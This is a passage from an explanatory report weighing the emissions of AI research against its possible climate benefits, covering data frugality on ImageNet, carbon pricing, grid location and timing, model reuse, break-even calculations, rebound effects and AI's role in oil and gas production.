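Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) apply the same thinking to dataset size in their ICML position paper, *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*. They define data frugality as getting the most learning out of each example by removing redundant or uninformative examples. They argue that researchers praise it without checking how much it saves. Of ten papers they sampled on methods for selecting smaller training sets, eight gave computational efficiency as a reason and three gave energy efficiency, but only six reported the time saved and only one reported the energy saved.

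To show what is at stake, Wilson and colleagues estimated the emissions from training on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs that computer vision researchers have used as a standard test for more than a decade. They used ChatGPT to go through papers accepted from 2017 to 2022 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and find those that had trained a model on ImageNet from scratch. They extended the trend to 2025 and applied the yearly shares to a database of publications that mention ImageNet, which gave 46,179 training runs over nine years. One run of a typical model, with 300 passes through the data at 0.394 kWh each, uses about 118 kWh. The total is therefore:

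- 46,179 × 0.394 × 300 ≈ 5.46 million kWh, or 5.46 GWh
- 5.46 GWh × 445 g/kWh ≈ 2,429 tonnes of CO2e

That is about what 514 people emit in a year at the world average. Storing one copy of the dataset per run for a year would add about 160 tonnes.

Wilson and colleagues made two mistakes in counting training runs. They applied the yearly shares in reverse order, using the 2025 share with the 2017 publications and so on, which made the count too high. In the right order, their method gives about 41,000 runs. They also multiplied the number of publications that mention ImageNet by the share of *all* ICLR papers that trained on it, which fell from 14% to a projected 8.5%. Among ICLR papers that mention ImageNet, between 25% and 37% trained on it, so this mistake made the count too low. With both corrections, the estimate rises to about 115,000 runs, 13.6 GWh and 6,000 tonnes.

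Wilson and colleagues call their figure a strict lower bound because it counts one run per paper and leaves out unpublished work. It could still be too high, because papers outside ICLR may train from scratch less often and some researchers stop well before 300 passes. The stated 2.5% margin, based on one mistake in 40 papers, covers only errors in ChatGPT's labels, so it greatly understates the uncertainty. The method supports little more precision than "a few thousand tonnes". That total, for tens of thousands of papers over nine years, is similar to the 4,251 tonnes from developing Olmo 3 alone.

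#### What happens when a quarter of the data goes

Two earlier studies, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, provide the evidence that researchers can do without some of ImageNet. Dyn-Unc, a method that favours images on which a model's predictions remain uncertain during training, removed 25% of the images without reducing accuracy. InfoMax, which searches for the most informative subset, could also remove at least 25% without a loss. Both did better than removing images at random.

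Wilson and colleagues then measured the electricity for one pass through the data, with all the images and with a random quarter of them removed:

| Model | All images (kWh) | 25% removed (kWh) | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.280 | 0.199 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.394 | 0.265 | 33% |
| Swin-T | 0.700 | 0.530 | 24% |

The accuracy and energy figures come from different experiments, none of which measured both for the same training run. The energy test also removed images at random, which lowers accuracy. Combining the results is still reasonable, because a processor uses about as much energy on one photograph as on another of the same size. Oddly, removing 25% of the images saved up to 33% of the energy. The machine may have loaded the smaller dataset more efficiently, in which case other machines would save less.

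Choosing the images also takes energy. Dyn-Unc can require as much computation as a full training run, so at these rates it takes three or four later runs to save as much energy as the selection used. A team that trains one model once would use less energy by training on all the images. The method makes most sense when a dataset's publisher selects the images and thousands of others use the result. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a reduced ImageNet, shared from the beginning, would have saved 621 to 854 tonnes.

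Selection can also serve other purposes. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, where 99% of the examples of each digit had the same colour, a classifier tended to learn the colour instead of the shape. Training on a smaller set with balanced colours reduced this.

#### Objections to data frugality

The most common objection to training on less data is that more data has reliably improved models, so cutting it could slow progress. Wilson and colleagues reply that the gains are shrinking and that large datasets contain a lot of repetition. They cite work in which language models trained well on as little as 30% of the original text. But their own experiments use only images, and they accept that the results may not hold for the datasets used to train the largest models.

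A harder problem is that selecting data for good average accuracy could remove rare examples that a model needs. A self-driving car, for instance, may have to recognise something that appears in only a handful of its training images. Image generators also need unusual examples, so a subset that works for classification may work poorly for them. Robotics researchers often have too few demonstrations to begin with. Wilson and colleagues largely concede these points and conclude that frugality depends on the task.

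They also concede that researchers may use the savings to run more experiments, and that smaller datasets can make results harder to compare. A benchmark is much less useful if everyone trains on a different subset, so a shared subset would work better. They respond to the worry that calls for restraint could become an excuse to shut people out by arguing that smaller datasets let more people take part.

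### What a carbon price would change

Economists often suggest charging people for the damage their emissions cause, so that they consider it without needing a special rule. Henderson and colleagues applied this idea to their own paper using the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated long-term damage, in money, from one more tonne of CO2. Their experiments emitted 8.021 kg. Counting only damage to the United States, they valued this at 38 cents, or about $47 a tonne, with a range of zero to 95 cents.

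Suppose a laboratory charges itself a much higher price, $200 a tonne. On a grid at 445 g/kWh, a GPU that draws 0.7 kW, including its share of the other equipment, causes 0.7 × 0.445 = 0.31 kg of emissions an hour, for a charge of about 6 cents.

Two prices quoted by Schwartz and colleagues give an idea of how the carbon charge compares with the cost of computing. Training the language model Grover took 256 of Google's chips for two weeks, at an estimated $25,000, or 29 cents per chip-hour. If those chips drew 0.208 kW each, like the ones in the Evolved Transformer search, the carbon charge would have been just under 2 cents per chip-hour and added about 6% to the bill. At 0.7 kW it would have added 21%. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs for a single game and cost over $1,000 an hour. Even at a generous 150 watts per processor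 and 350 per GPU, the charge comes to about $34 an hour, or 3%.

These prices are from 2019 and computing costs have changed since, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Even so, a carbon price of this size would probably stop few experiments. A team willing to spend $25,000 on a training run would likely also spend $26,600.

A charge could matter more at universities where researchers use a shared cluster for free, because six cents an hour would be the only price they see. Their project would pay about $620 for 10,000 hours of tuning. The charge would also differ greatly between small and large projects. At $200 a tonne, it would be $19 for all the ClimateBERT experiments and about $850,000 for the development of Olmo 3.

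The carbon charge varies most with location. On Quebec's grid, which emits about 30 g/kWh, the charge for the same GPU-hour is 0.4 cents instead of 6. A carbon price would therefore affect where people run experiments more than which experiments they run.

### Where and when to run an experiment

Moving a job to a cleaner grid is one of the few ways to cut emissions without changing the research. Training a model rarely requires quick replies to a user, so the computer can be on another continent. Henderson and colleagues calculated that a job in Quebec, which relies on hydroelectric power, would emit about a thirtieth as much as the same job in Estonia, which burned oil shale.

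In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) compared sixteen regions of Microsoft's cloud service. Training a small version of BERT on eight GPUs for 36 hours would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. The gap is much narrower than thirtyfold, partly because they looked at different places and partly because they used marginal carbon intensity, which covers only the power stations that respond when demand rises. A grid may get most of its electricity from dams already running at full capacity, but burn gas to power an additional server. Marginal intensity is more relevant to deciding whether to move a job, but it is harder to estimate.

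Dodge and colleagues also tested two ways of choosing the time, using data for 2020. A job could start at the best moment in the next 24 hours, or it could pause whenever the electricity was dirty. The average savings depended on how long the job was:

| Job | Length | Best start within 24 hours | Pausing, with up to twice the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201, an image classifier | Under half an hour | 25.9% | 3.1% |
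| Adapting BERT to a task | 6 hours | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Training BERT | 36 hours | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| Part of the training of a 6-billion-parameter model | 8 days | 0.5% | 11.4% |

A short job can run entirely during the cleanest part of the day, while a week-long job runs through clean and dirty hours whenever it starts. Jobs that emitted almost nothing therefore had the largest percentage savings. DenseNet 201 used 0.04 kWh, while the 6-billion-parameter model used almost 14,000 kWh. The calculated savings were the maximum possible, because the calculation assumed perfect knowledge of the grid's future emissions.

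Newer work is less encouraging about delaying jobs until electricity is cleaner. In *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), simulations with electricity data from 158 regions gave average savings of 2.06%, 0.74% and 2.85% for three sets of jobs, compared with up to 40% in earlier research. The earlier figures were higher partly because those studies counted only the jobs themselves and left out the power that servers draw while idle. For one of the three sets, saving about 2% meant delaying jobs by an average of 14 hours. Waiting also brings little or no benefit where electricity is equally dirty all day, as *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) found for South Africa, even when jobs could be shifted within a four-day window.

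Location still makes a difference. In the simulations for *CATS* (2026), sending jobs to cleaner regions cut emissions by 27.5%, while delaying them cut emissions by about 2%. The general reason, given in *CarbonEdge* (2025), is that carbon intensity differs much more between places than over time in any one place. The saving in *CATS* was limited because each region had only 65 GPUs and the cleaner regions filled up. The same would happen if every researcher tried to move their jobs to Quebec. Some researchers can't move their jobs, because they have free access to a university cluster and would have to pay for a cloud service, or because the law requires their data to stay in the country.

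Dodge and colleagues add that such measures take time researchers might use better. An engineer could spend a week making a program 10% more efficient when moving it to another region would have halved its emissions.

### When a costly experiment saves emissions

An experiment that produces a reusable model can spare other people from running their own, although all these proposals treat high-emission experiments as something to avoid. Schwartz and colleagues called the practice of releasing trained models a "green success" for this reason. Henderson and colleagues ask researchers to count the emissions of future replications when deciding whether to release code and models.

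Adapting a released model can take much less energy than training a new one. Dodge and colleagues measured 37.3 kWh for training a small BERT model and 3.1 kWh for adapting it to a particular task. At those rates, 100 teams that each trained and adapted their own model would use 100 × 40.4 = 4,040 kWh. If one team trained and released a model and all 100 adapted it, they would use 37.3 + 310 = 347 kWh, or 91% less.

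This calculation underestimates the energy used to produce the released model because it leaves out the experiments that led to it. If the final run accounted for only 15% of the total, as for Olmo 3, development took 37.3 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 249 kWh in total. Each team that adapts the model instead of training its own saves 37.3 kWh, so it takes seven such teams to offset the development.

It also assumes that everyone who uses the model would otherwise have trained one. Many would have done nothing or used something simpler, and for them the 3.1 kWh is extra. If only one user in ten would have trained a model, that user saves 37.3 kWh and the other nine add 9 × 3.1 = 27.9 kWh. The net saving is 9.4 kWh per ten users, so the model needs about 265 users to break even. If fewer than about 8% would have trained their own, the model never breaks even, because each new group of users adds more than it saves.

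An experiment with high emissions can reduce emissions overall if many people need nearly the same model, would otherwise have trained it themselves, and can adapt it with little compute. That was plausible for BERT, which a university group could train. It is much less plausible for a model on the scale of GPT-4, because almost none of its users could have built one. Such a model may be worth its emissions for other reasons, but its developers can't assume that every user would otherwise have trained their own.

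Before starting an experiment, a team can check whether somebody has already released a suitable model. If so, adapting that model produces the lowest emissions. If the team trains its own model, it can publish it along with the settings that failed, so that others don't repeat the search for settings that work.

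## How can climate benefits be weighed against climate costs?

A team that plans to train a model can estimate the emissions from training, but it is much harder to predict how other people's use of the model will affect emissions, since it may raise or lower them. Hershcovich and colleagues point to a framework by Lynn Kaack and colleagues (2022), which divides machine learning's effects on emissions into three categories. Computing impacts come from the electricity and hardware needed to build and run models. Application impacts come from the immediate use of a model, and system-level impacts come from the changes in prices, habits or infrastructure that follow.

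| Category | Helpful example | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A controller heats a building with less energy | An oil company finds and extracts more oil at lower cost |
| System-level | Faster battery research makes electric cars cheap, and charging stations spread | Self-driving cars are so convenient that people stop taking the train |

The impacts that are easiest to measure may not be the largest. Researchers can measure a server's electricity use, but not how many people would have taken the train if nobody had invented self-driving cars.

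*AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) gives an example of the possible difference in scale. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced an AI partnership that they said could raise Exxon's output by as much as 50,000 barrels of oil a day. Burning a barrel of oil emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2, so burning that much would emit about 7.3 million tonnes a year, some 1,700 times as much as the whole development of Olmo 3. Much of this oil would probably replace oil from other producers, but even if only a tenth of it were extra, that tenth would emit about 170 times as much each year as Olmo 3's whole development.

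### Three scopes for a single paper

For individual papers, the three scopes that Hershcovich and colleagues adapted from company accounts are a simpler scheme. Applied to ClimateBERT, they look like this:

| Scope | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions from the paper's own experiments | About 95 kg for ClimateBERT |
| 2 | Help for other researchers and practitioners in reducing emissions | Another group adapts ClimateBERT instead of training its own model |
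| 3 | Use of the technology to reduce emissions, or other positive impact | An investor uses it to find vague promises and presses the company to act |

Scopes 2 and 3 overlap, since a practitioner who cuts emissions with the technology fits both. More seriously, both cover only benefits. If an oil company used a language model to search old drilling reports for promising sites, the extra emissions would not fall under any scope. An author could therefore follow the scheme without considering harmful uses.

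The climate performance model card has the same bias, because it includes an item for expected positive impact but none for expected harm. Authors whose work is unlikely to help the climate directly can instead classify it as fundamental theory, a building-block tool, an applicable tool or a deployed application, and explain how it might lead to something useful.

Hershcovich and colleagues also tell people not to use the card to assess a model's net climate impact, which they say "cannot be measured objectively". This is consistent with asking for expected benefits if those benefits are described and not deducted from the emissions. The card gives emissions in kilograms and benefits as notes, so readers have no figure to subtract. An author can write that ClimateBERT may help investors detect greenwashing without suggesting that this cancels out the 95 kg of emissions. If authors could subtract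 the savings they hoped for, almost any project could report a negative total.

Their explanation fits less well. They say the card is about "first order effects", but a benefit that depends on what an investor does later is not a first order effect. They also want researchers to consider environmental impact when choosing experiments, which requires judging net impact somehow, even if the card is the wrong place to do it.

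Any comparison of tonnes of CO2e with better health or new knowledge depends partly on people's priorities. When costs and benefits are both measured in tonnes, most of the difficulty is in predicting how others will use the research. Such predictions can be badly wrong, but researchers can write them down and check them later.

### A break-even calculation for 95 kg

For a project that hopes to reduce emissions, a simple projection is:

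expected saving = chance of adoption × share owed to the research × tonnes avoided

Suppose a team plans a tool that finds weak climate targets in company reports, and expects to emit 95 kg building it. The chance of adoption is the probability that somebody uses the tool and a company cuts its emissions as a result. The share is the part of the cut that the team can reasonably credit to its research and not to investors, regulators or the company's engineers. These are three invented sets of inputs:

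| Inputs | Chance of adoption | Share | Tonnes avoided | Expected saving | After subtracting 95 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 5% | 50 | 12.5 kg | 82.5 kg more emissions |
| Middling | 1% | 10% | 100 | 100 kg | 5 kg less emissions |
| Hopeful | 5% | 20% | 1,000 | 10,000 kg | 9,905 kg less emissions |

Any of these rows would be hard to prove wrong before the project starts. The inputs differ by factors of 10, 4 and 20, so the results differ by a factor of 800, and the answer changes from a net cost to a net saving.

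The expected saving is an average over many possible outcomes. In the middle case, 99 projects in 100 save nothing, and one gets credit for 10 tonnes. Together, a hundred such projects would emit 9.5 tonnes to save 10. A funder has better grounds for backing all hundred than a single team has for promising a saving.

It may be more useful to ask how many tonnes of emissions a project would have to help avoid to break even. With a 1% chance of adoption and a 10% share, the team has to help avoid 0.095 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 95 tonnes, which seems possible for a single large company. With the same chance and share, a project that emitted as much as the development of Olmo 3 would have to help avoid about 4.25 million tonnes. The calculation is therefore a serious test for large projects but not for small ones, which almost any believable benefit can justify.

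The calculation should also include harmful uses. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a company adapts the same tool to find drilling sites, adding 1,000 tonnes of emissions, and that 10% of those emissions are attributable to the research. The expected harm is 100 kg, which turns the small saving in the middling case into a net increase of 95 kg.

#### Why the calculation needs a counterfactual

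"Tonnes avoided" can only be measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the research. If a new law would have forced the company to make the same 100-tonne cut at the same time, the tool avoided nothing. If the law would have forced the cut a year later, the tool avoided only that year's emissions.

The alternative to a new model may also be an older model, a keyword search or a person reading the report. If a keyword search would have found nine of the ten weak targets that the new model found, the new model added only the tenth. A team that compares its model with doing nothing will exaggerate the benefit, just as a researcher can make a method look good by comparing it with a weak baseline.

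Crediting research with only its share of an emissions saving prevents people from claiming the same saving several times. If the researchers, an investor and a regulator each claim all of the same 100-tonne saving, their claims add up to 300 tonnes.

### The strongest estimates of large savings

Estimates for AI as a whole multiply similar guesses across entire industries. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *AI and climate change* that widely using existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2035. That equals 4% of global emissions from burning fuel in 2024, and is three to four times as much as the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035. The savings would come from many modest improvements. Better control of heating and ventilation, for example, can save around 10%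 of a building's energy use, and better routes and driving can make transport 5–10% more efficient.

This is an estimate of potential rather than a forecast. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure widespread adoption, and that without the right conditions the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the IEA's 2026 estimate that, if deployment scales up, existing AI applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, around 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use worldwide.

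Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, arrived at a much larger figure from only three sectors. One gigatonne (Gt) is a billion tonnes:

| Sector | How AI is supposed to help | Saving in 2035 (Gt CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better forecasts and grid management get more out of wind and solar power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins become tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
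| Cars | More people share vehicles, and electric cars become cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

To estimate how fast people would adopt a low-carbon product, Stern and colleagues rated its affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale from dark red to dark green. They did this for a future with AI and one without, then converted the ratings into market shares using curves that show how earlier technologies spread. The resulting emissions estimate, in gigatonnes, therefore depends on judgements such as that AI will make plant-based cheese taste better.

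The result depends heavily on alternative proteins, which reach 8–14% of the market without AI but 27–50% in the most optimistic AI scenario. They account for more than half of the 5.4 Gt and nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals. Without them, the estimate would be about 2.3 to 2.4 Gt, which is still more than the 0.4 to 1.6 Gt that Stern and colleagues expect from powering data centres and AI.

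They therefore have a fair argument that the potential savings are larger than the emissions from computing. But they did not calculate AI's net effect, because they left out rebound effects and AI's use in high-emission industries such as oil and gas.

Six of the eight authors worked wholly or partly for Systemiq, a climate-focused investment and consulting firm, which holds the study's data but does not publish it. Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, had also written about AI's climate benefits in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, 2024), a guest post on Google's sustainability website with the same main title as the study. This is not evidence that Google influenced the study, but earlier estimates did come from companies that sell AI. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC put the potential at 1 to 2.5 Gt by 2030, and Google and the Boston Consulting Group at 2.6 to 5.3 Gt.

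*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), published by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, examined the evidence behind prominent claims that AI will help the climate. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, 36% cited nothing, and the rest cited other material, such as company websites. A claim without a citation may still be true, so the audit is better evidence of how people argue for AI than of AI's effect on the climate. It does suggest that outsiders would struggle to check most of the promised savings.

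### How rebound effects reduce savings

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied this idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on their paper, distinguishes direct from indirect rebound. In a direct rebound, people use an AI system more because it has become more efficient. In an indirect rebound, AI saves people time or money, which they spend on something else that uses resources.

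*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand must be elastic, meaning that people buy considerably more when the price falls. Economists express this with a number called the price elasticity of demand, *ε*. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* and the price falls in proportion, then under a standard simplification:

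new energy use = old energy use × *e*^(*ε* − 1)

Suppose efficiency doubles, so that each use takes half the energy and costs half as much:

| Elasticity | Use | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises by 183% | Rises by 41% |

Some of the saving is lost whenever the elasticity is above zero, but total energy use rises only when it is above one. The table also applies only if energy is the whole cost. If electricity made up only a tenth of the price, doubling the efficiency would lower the price by just 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use would then rise by about 8%, and total energy use would fall by 46%. In computing, however, more efficient chips often lower the hardware cost per calculation too, so the price can fall much further.

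The break-even calculation can account for rebound by reducing the tonnes avoided. If rebound cancelled 10–20% of a tool's savings, much as it can in efficient buildings, the middling case above would save only 80 to 90 kg, less than the project emits.

Indirect rebound is harder to trace because the extra emissions may come from an unrelated part of the economy. In MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), the management professor John Sterman gives the example of a household that saves thousands of dollars a year by driving an electric car. When he asks students and executives what they would do with the money, they often mention buying more things or taking the family to Disney World. The trip's emissions can exceed those the car avoided.

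Risks of this kind are particularly large in transport. The IEA warns that people leaving public transport for self-driving cars could help to cancel out AI's savings. *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* finds that digital and AI applications in transport and buildings pose about five times the emissions risk of data centres and other infrastructure. It also finds that existing near-term estimates of AI's impact are biased towards optimism.

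### When AI helps to produce oil and gas

Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev estimated the climate impact of one of the largest harmful applications in an August 2026 study in *npj Climate Action*. The Alpines are former Microsoft employees who founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign in 2024, and Chepeliev studies global trade at Purdue University. They use "enabled emissions" to mean pollution that a technology makes possible without emitting it directly, such as the CO2 from burning oil that a company found with AI.

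The researchers collected data and forecasts on how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels and in renewable energy. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, they fed these gains into a simulation of the world economy and adjusted it to match the IEA's projections for 2035. They ran 64 scenarios, ranging from no AI adoption to heavy use. Such a simulation partly addresses the counterfactual problem in the Exxon example, because it can let cheaper oil from one producer replace oil from another.

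Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* reports that AI increased global emissions by 0.47 to 1.8 Gt of CO2 a year, or 1.2–4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve productivity in renewable energy four to five times as much as in oil and gas. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) adds that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no productivity gain for fossil fuels, so presumably none of the other scenarios gave renewables such a large advantage.

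The imbalance is plausible because fossil fuels still supply over 80% of the world's primary energy. An equal percentage gain therefore affects far more fossil energy than renewable energy. Cheaper fossil fuel also encourages people to use more of it, while cheaper renewable power partly adds to the total energy supply instead of replacing coal and gas.

News reports emphasised that these emissions are 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centres, which implies that data centres emit about 0.14 Gt a year. With the IEA's figure of 0.18 Gt, from *AI and climate change*, the range would be 2.6 to 10 times. With either figure, the application has a larger impact than the computing in all of these cases.

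The result depends on productivity estimates, which vary widely. Goldman Sachs expects AI to cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by roughly 30% and raise recoverable reserves by 8–20%, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes lower figures from the IEA of a 10% cut in the cost of deepwater drilling and 5% more recoverable reserves. The study also leaves out possible breakthroughs in clean energy, such as fusion, but it excludes methane too, according to *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, so it may understate the harm from extra gas production.

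Two of the study's authors campaign on this subject, which is a reason to check their inputs carefully, as Systemiq's business is for those of Stern and colleagues. The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil industry trade group, told Axios that the industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions. If it meant emissions from producing oil, its reply doesn't address the study, because most of oil's emissions come from burning it.

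It would be a mistake to subtract these 0.47 to 1.8 Gt from the 3.2 to 5.4 Gt of savings that Stern and colleagues estimated. Both studies include AI's help for renewable electricity, which would be counted twice, and they assume different levels of adoption.

In *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (June 2026), Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues argue that the debate neglects AI applications that work against sustainability because people discuss either AI's own footprint or its environmental benefits. The paper proposes a category for these applications and contains no new measurements. It notes that AI can make deep-sea mining and targeted advertising more efficient, just as it can wind farms. It also cites research that found the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022.

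Kunkel and colleagues want AI companies to report the environmental effects of their customers' use of AI. The same argument would support a smaller change for research papers, where the card's item on positive impact could also cover the most likely harmful use.

### What if AI makes the whole economy grow faster?

The largest effect may come from economic growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate in which production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces production. In one of its two scenarios, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, AI sets off something like a new industrial revolution, and growth in income per person reaches 4.1% a year by 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI.

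The table shows annual emissions in 2100. The savings from applications are the amounts needed to make the published figures add up:

| | Like earlier information technology (Gt CO2) | Like an industrial revolution (Gt CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by changes in the wider economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
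| With AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

The extra warming by 2100 is 0.1°C in the first future and 0.8°C in the second. Ye and colleagues included AI's benefits in these estimates by assuming that its applications would cut emissions by 3 Gt in 2035, about midway between the estimates of the IEA and Stern and colleagues. For AI to stop raising emissions overall, its applications would have to make the world economy about 28% less carbon-intensive in the first future and 90% less in the second.

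These results depend on weak climate policy. The model's carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100. With the model's optimal carbon price, the climate costs of AI would cancel out 3.6% of its economic gains in the first future and 1.1% in the second, compared with about a fifth and a quarter under weak policy. Even under weak policy, AI leaves people better off overall in the model, despite making climate change worse.

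The computing figure for the second future, 40.4 Gt, is somewhat doubtful because it exceeds the world's total emissions from burning fuel in 2024. The model calculates it from the value of AI equipment and an assumption about how quickly that equipment gets cleaner, so a faster switch to clean electricity would lower it. The authors are academic economists, and Ye received funding from China's National Natural Science Foundation.

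*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a second model, En-ROADS, a climate simulator that MIT Sloan developed with the non-profit Climate Interactive. In the simulation, AI's direct emissions add roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and making AI four times as energy-efficient hardly changes the result. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, warming rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that a larger economy will keep emitting more unless governments act.

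Sterman and Turliuk also point out that any break-even calculation in tonnes ignores timing. AI emits now, while a new battery or reactor designed with its help may take decades to move from the laboratory to wide use. Suppose a project emits 100 tonnes in 2026 and avoids 100 tonnes in 2046. The totals balance, but the planet has been warmer for twenty years, and avoiding emissions later does not restore the ice that melted or the forests that burned in the meantime.

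### Can specialised models justify general-purpose ones?

Most of the claims in Joshi's audit concern what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that classify images or do another narrow task. General-purpose generative models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, account for most of the expected growth in energy use. Joshi found no example of a consumer generative system that had led to substantial, verifiable emission cuts, and calls it a "bait-and-switch" to defend generative AI by citing the benefits of traditional AI.

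The argument for crediting the whole field with climate benefits is that climate-focused and general-purpose research share chips, methods and researchers. ClimateBERT started from a general language model. The best system in the first ClimateCheck competition relied on Gemini to label evidence, and AI agents have translated an ocean model to run on modern processors. Some of these tools wouldn't exist if people had stopped funding general-purpose research because it didn't help the climate.

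One argument against using climate benefits to justify the current expansion of AI is that many of them don't depend on it. A grid operator can train a model to forecast wind power, and would save the same amount of emissions if nobody built another data centre for chatbots. ClimateBERT needed only a small general language model that was already available in 2022.

Comparing emissions with and without a system can show whether another system's savings justify running it. Suppose a forecasting tool emits 1 tonne and saves 50, while a chatbot emits 40 and saves nothing. Together they save a net 9 tonnes, so the field as a whole appears to benefit the climate. But without the chatbot the net saving would be 49 tonnes, so the forecasting tool's savings don't justify running the chatbot. If the tool depended on the chatbot's underlying model, however, giving up that model would also mean losing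 the tool's 50-tonne saving, so the joint figure of 9 tonnes would be the right one to use.

By this test, general-purpose models deserve some credit for the ocean model, which depended on recent AI agents, but little for a wind forecast. The estimates by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues compare the benefits of selected applications with the emissions of all data centres. This is a reasonable way to assess whether AI as a whole could offset its emissions, but it can't show whether a particular chatbot or data centre does.
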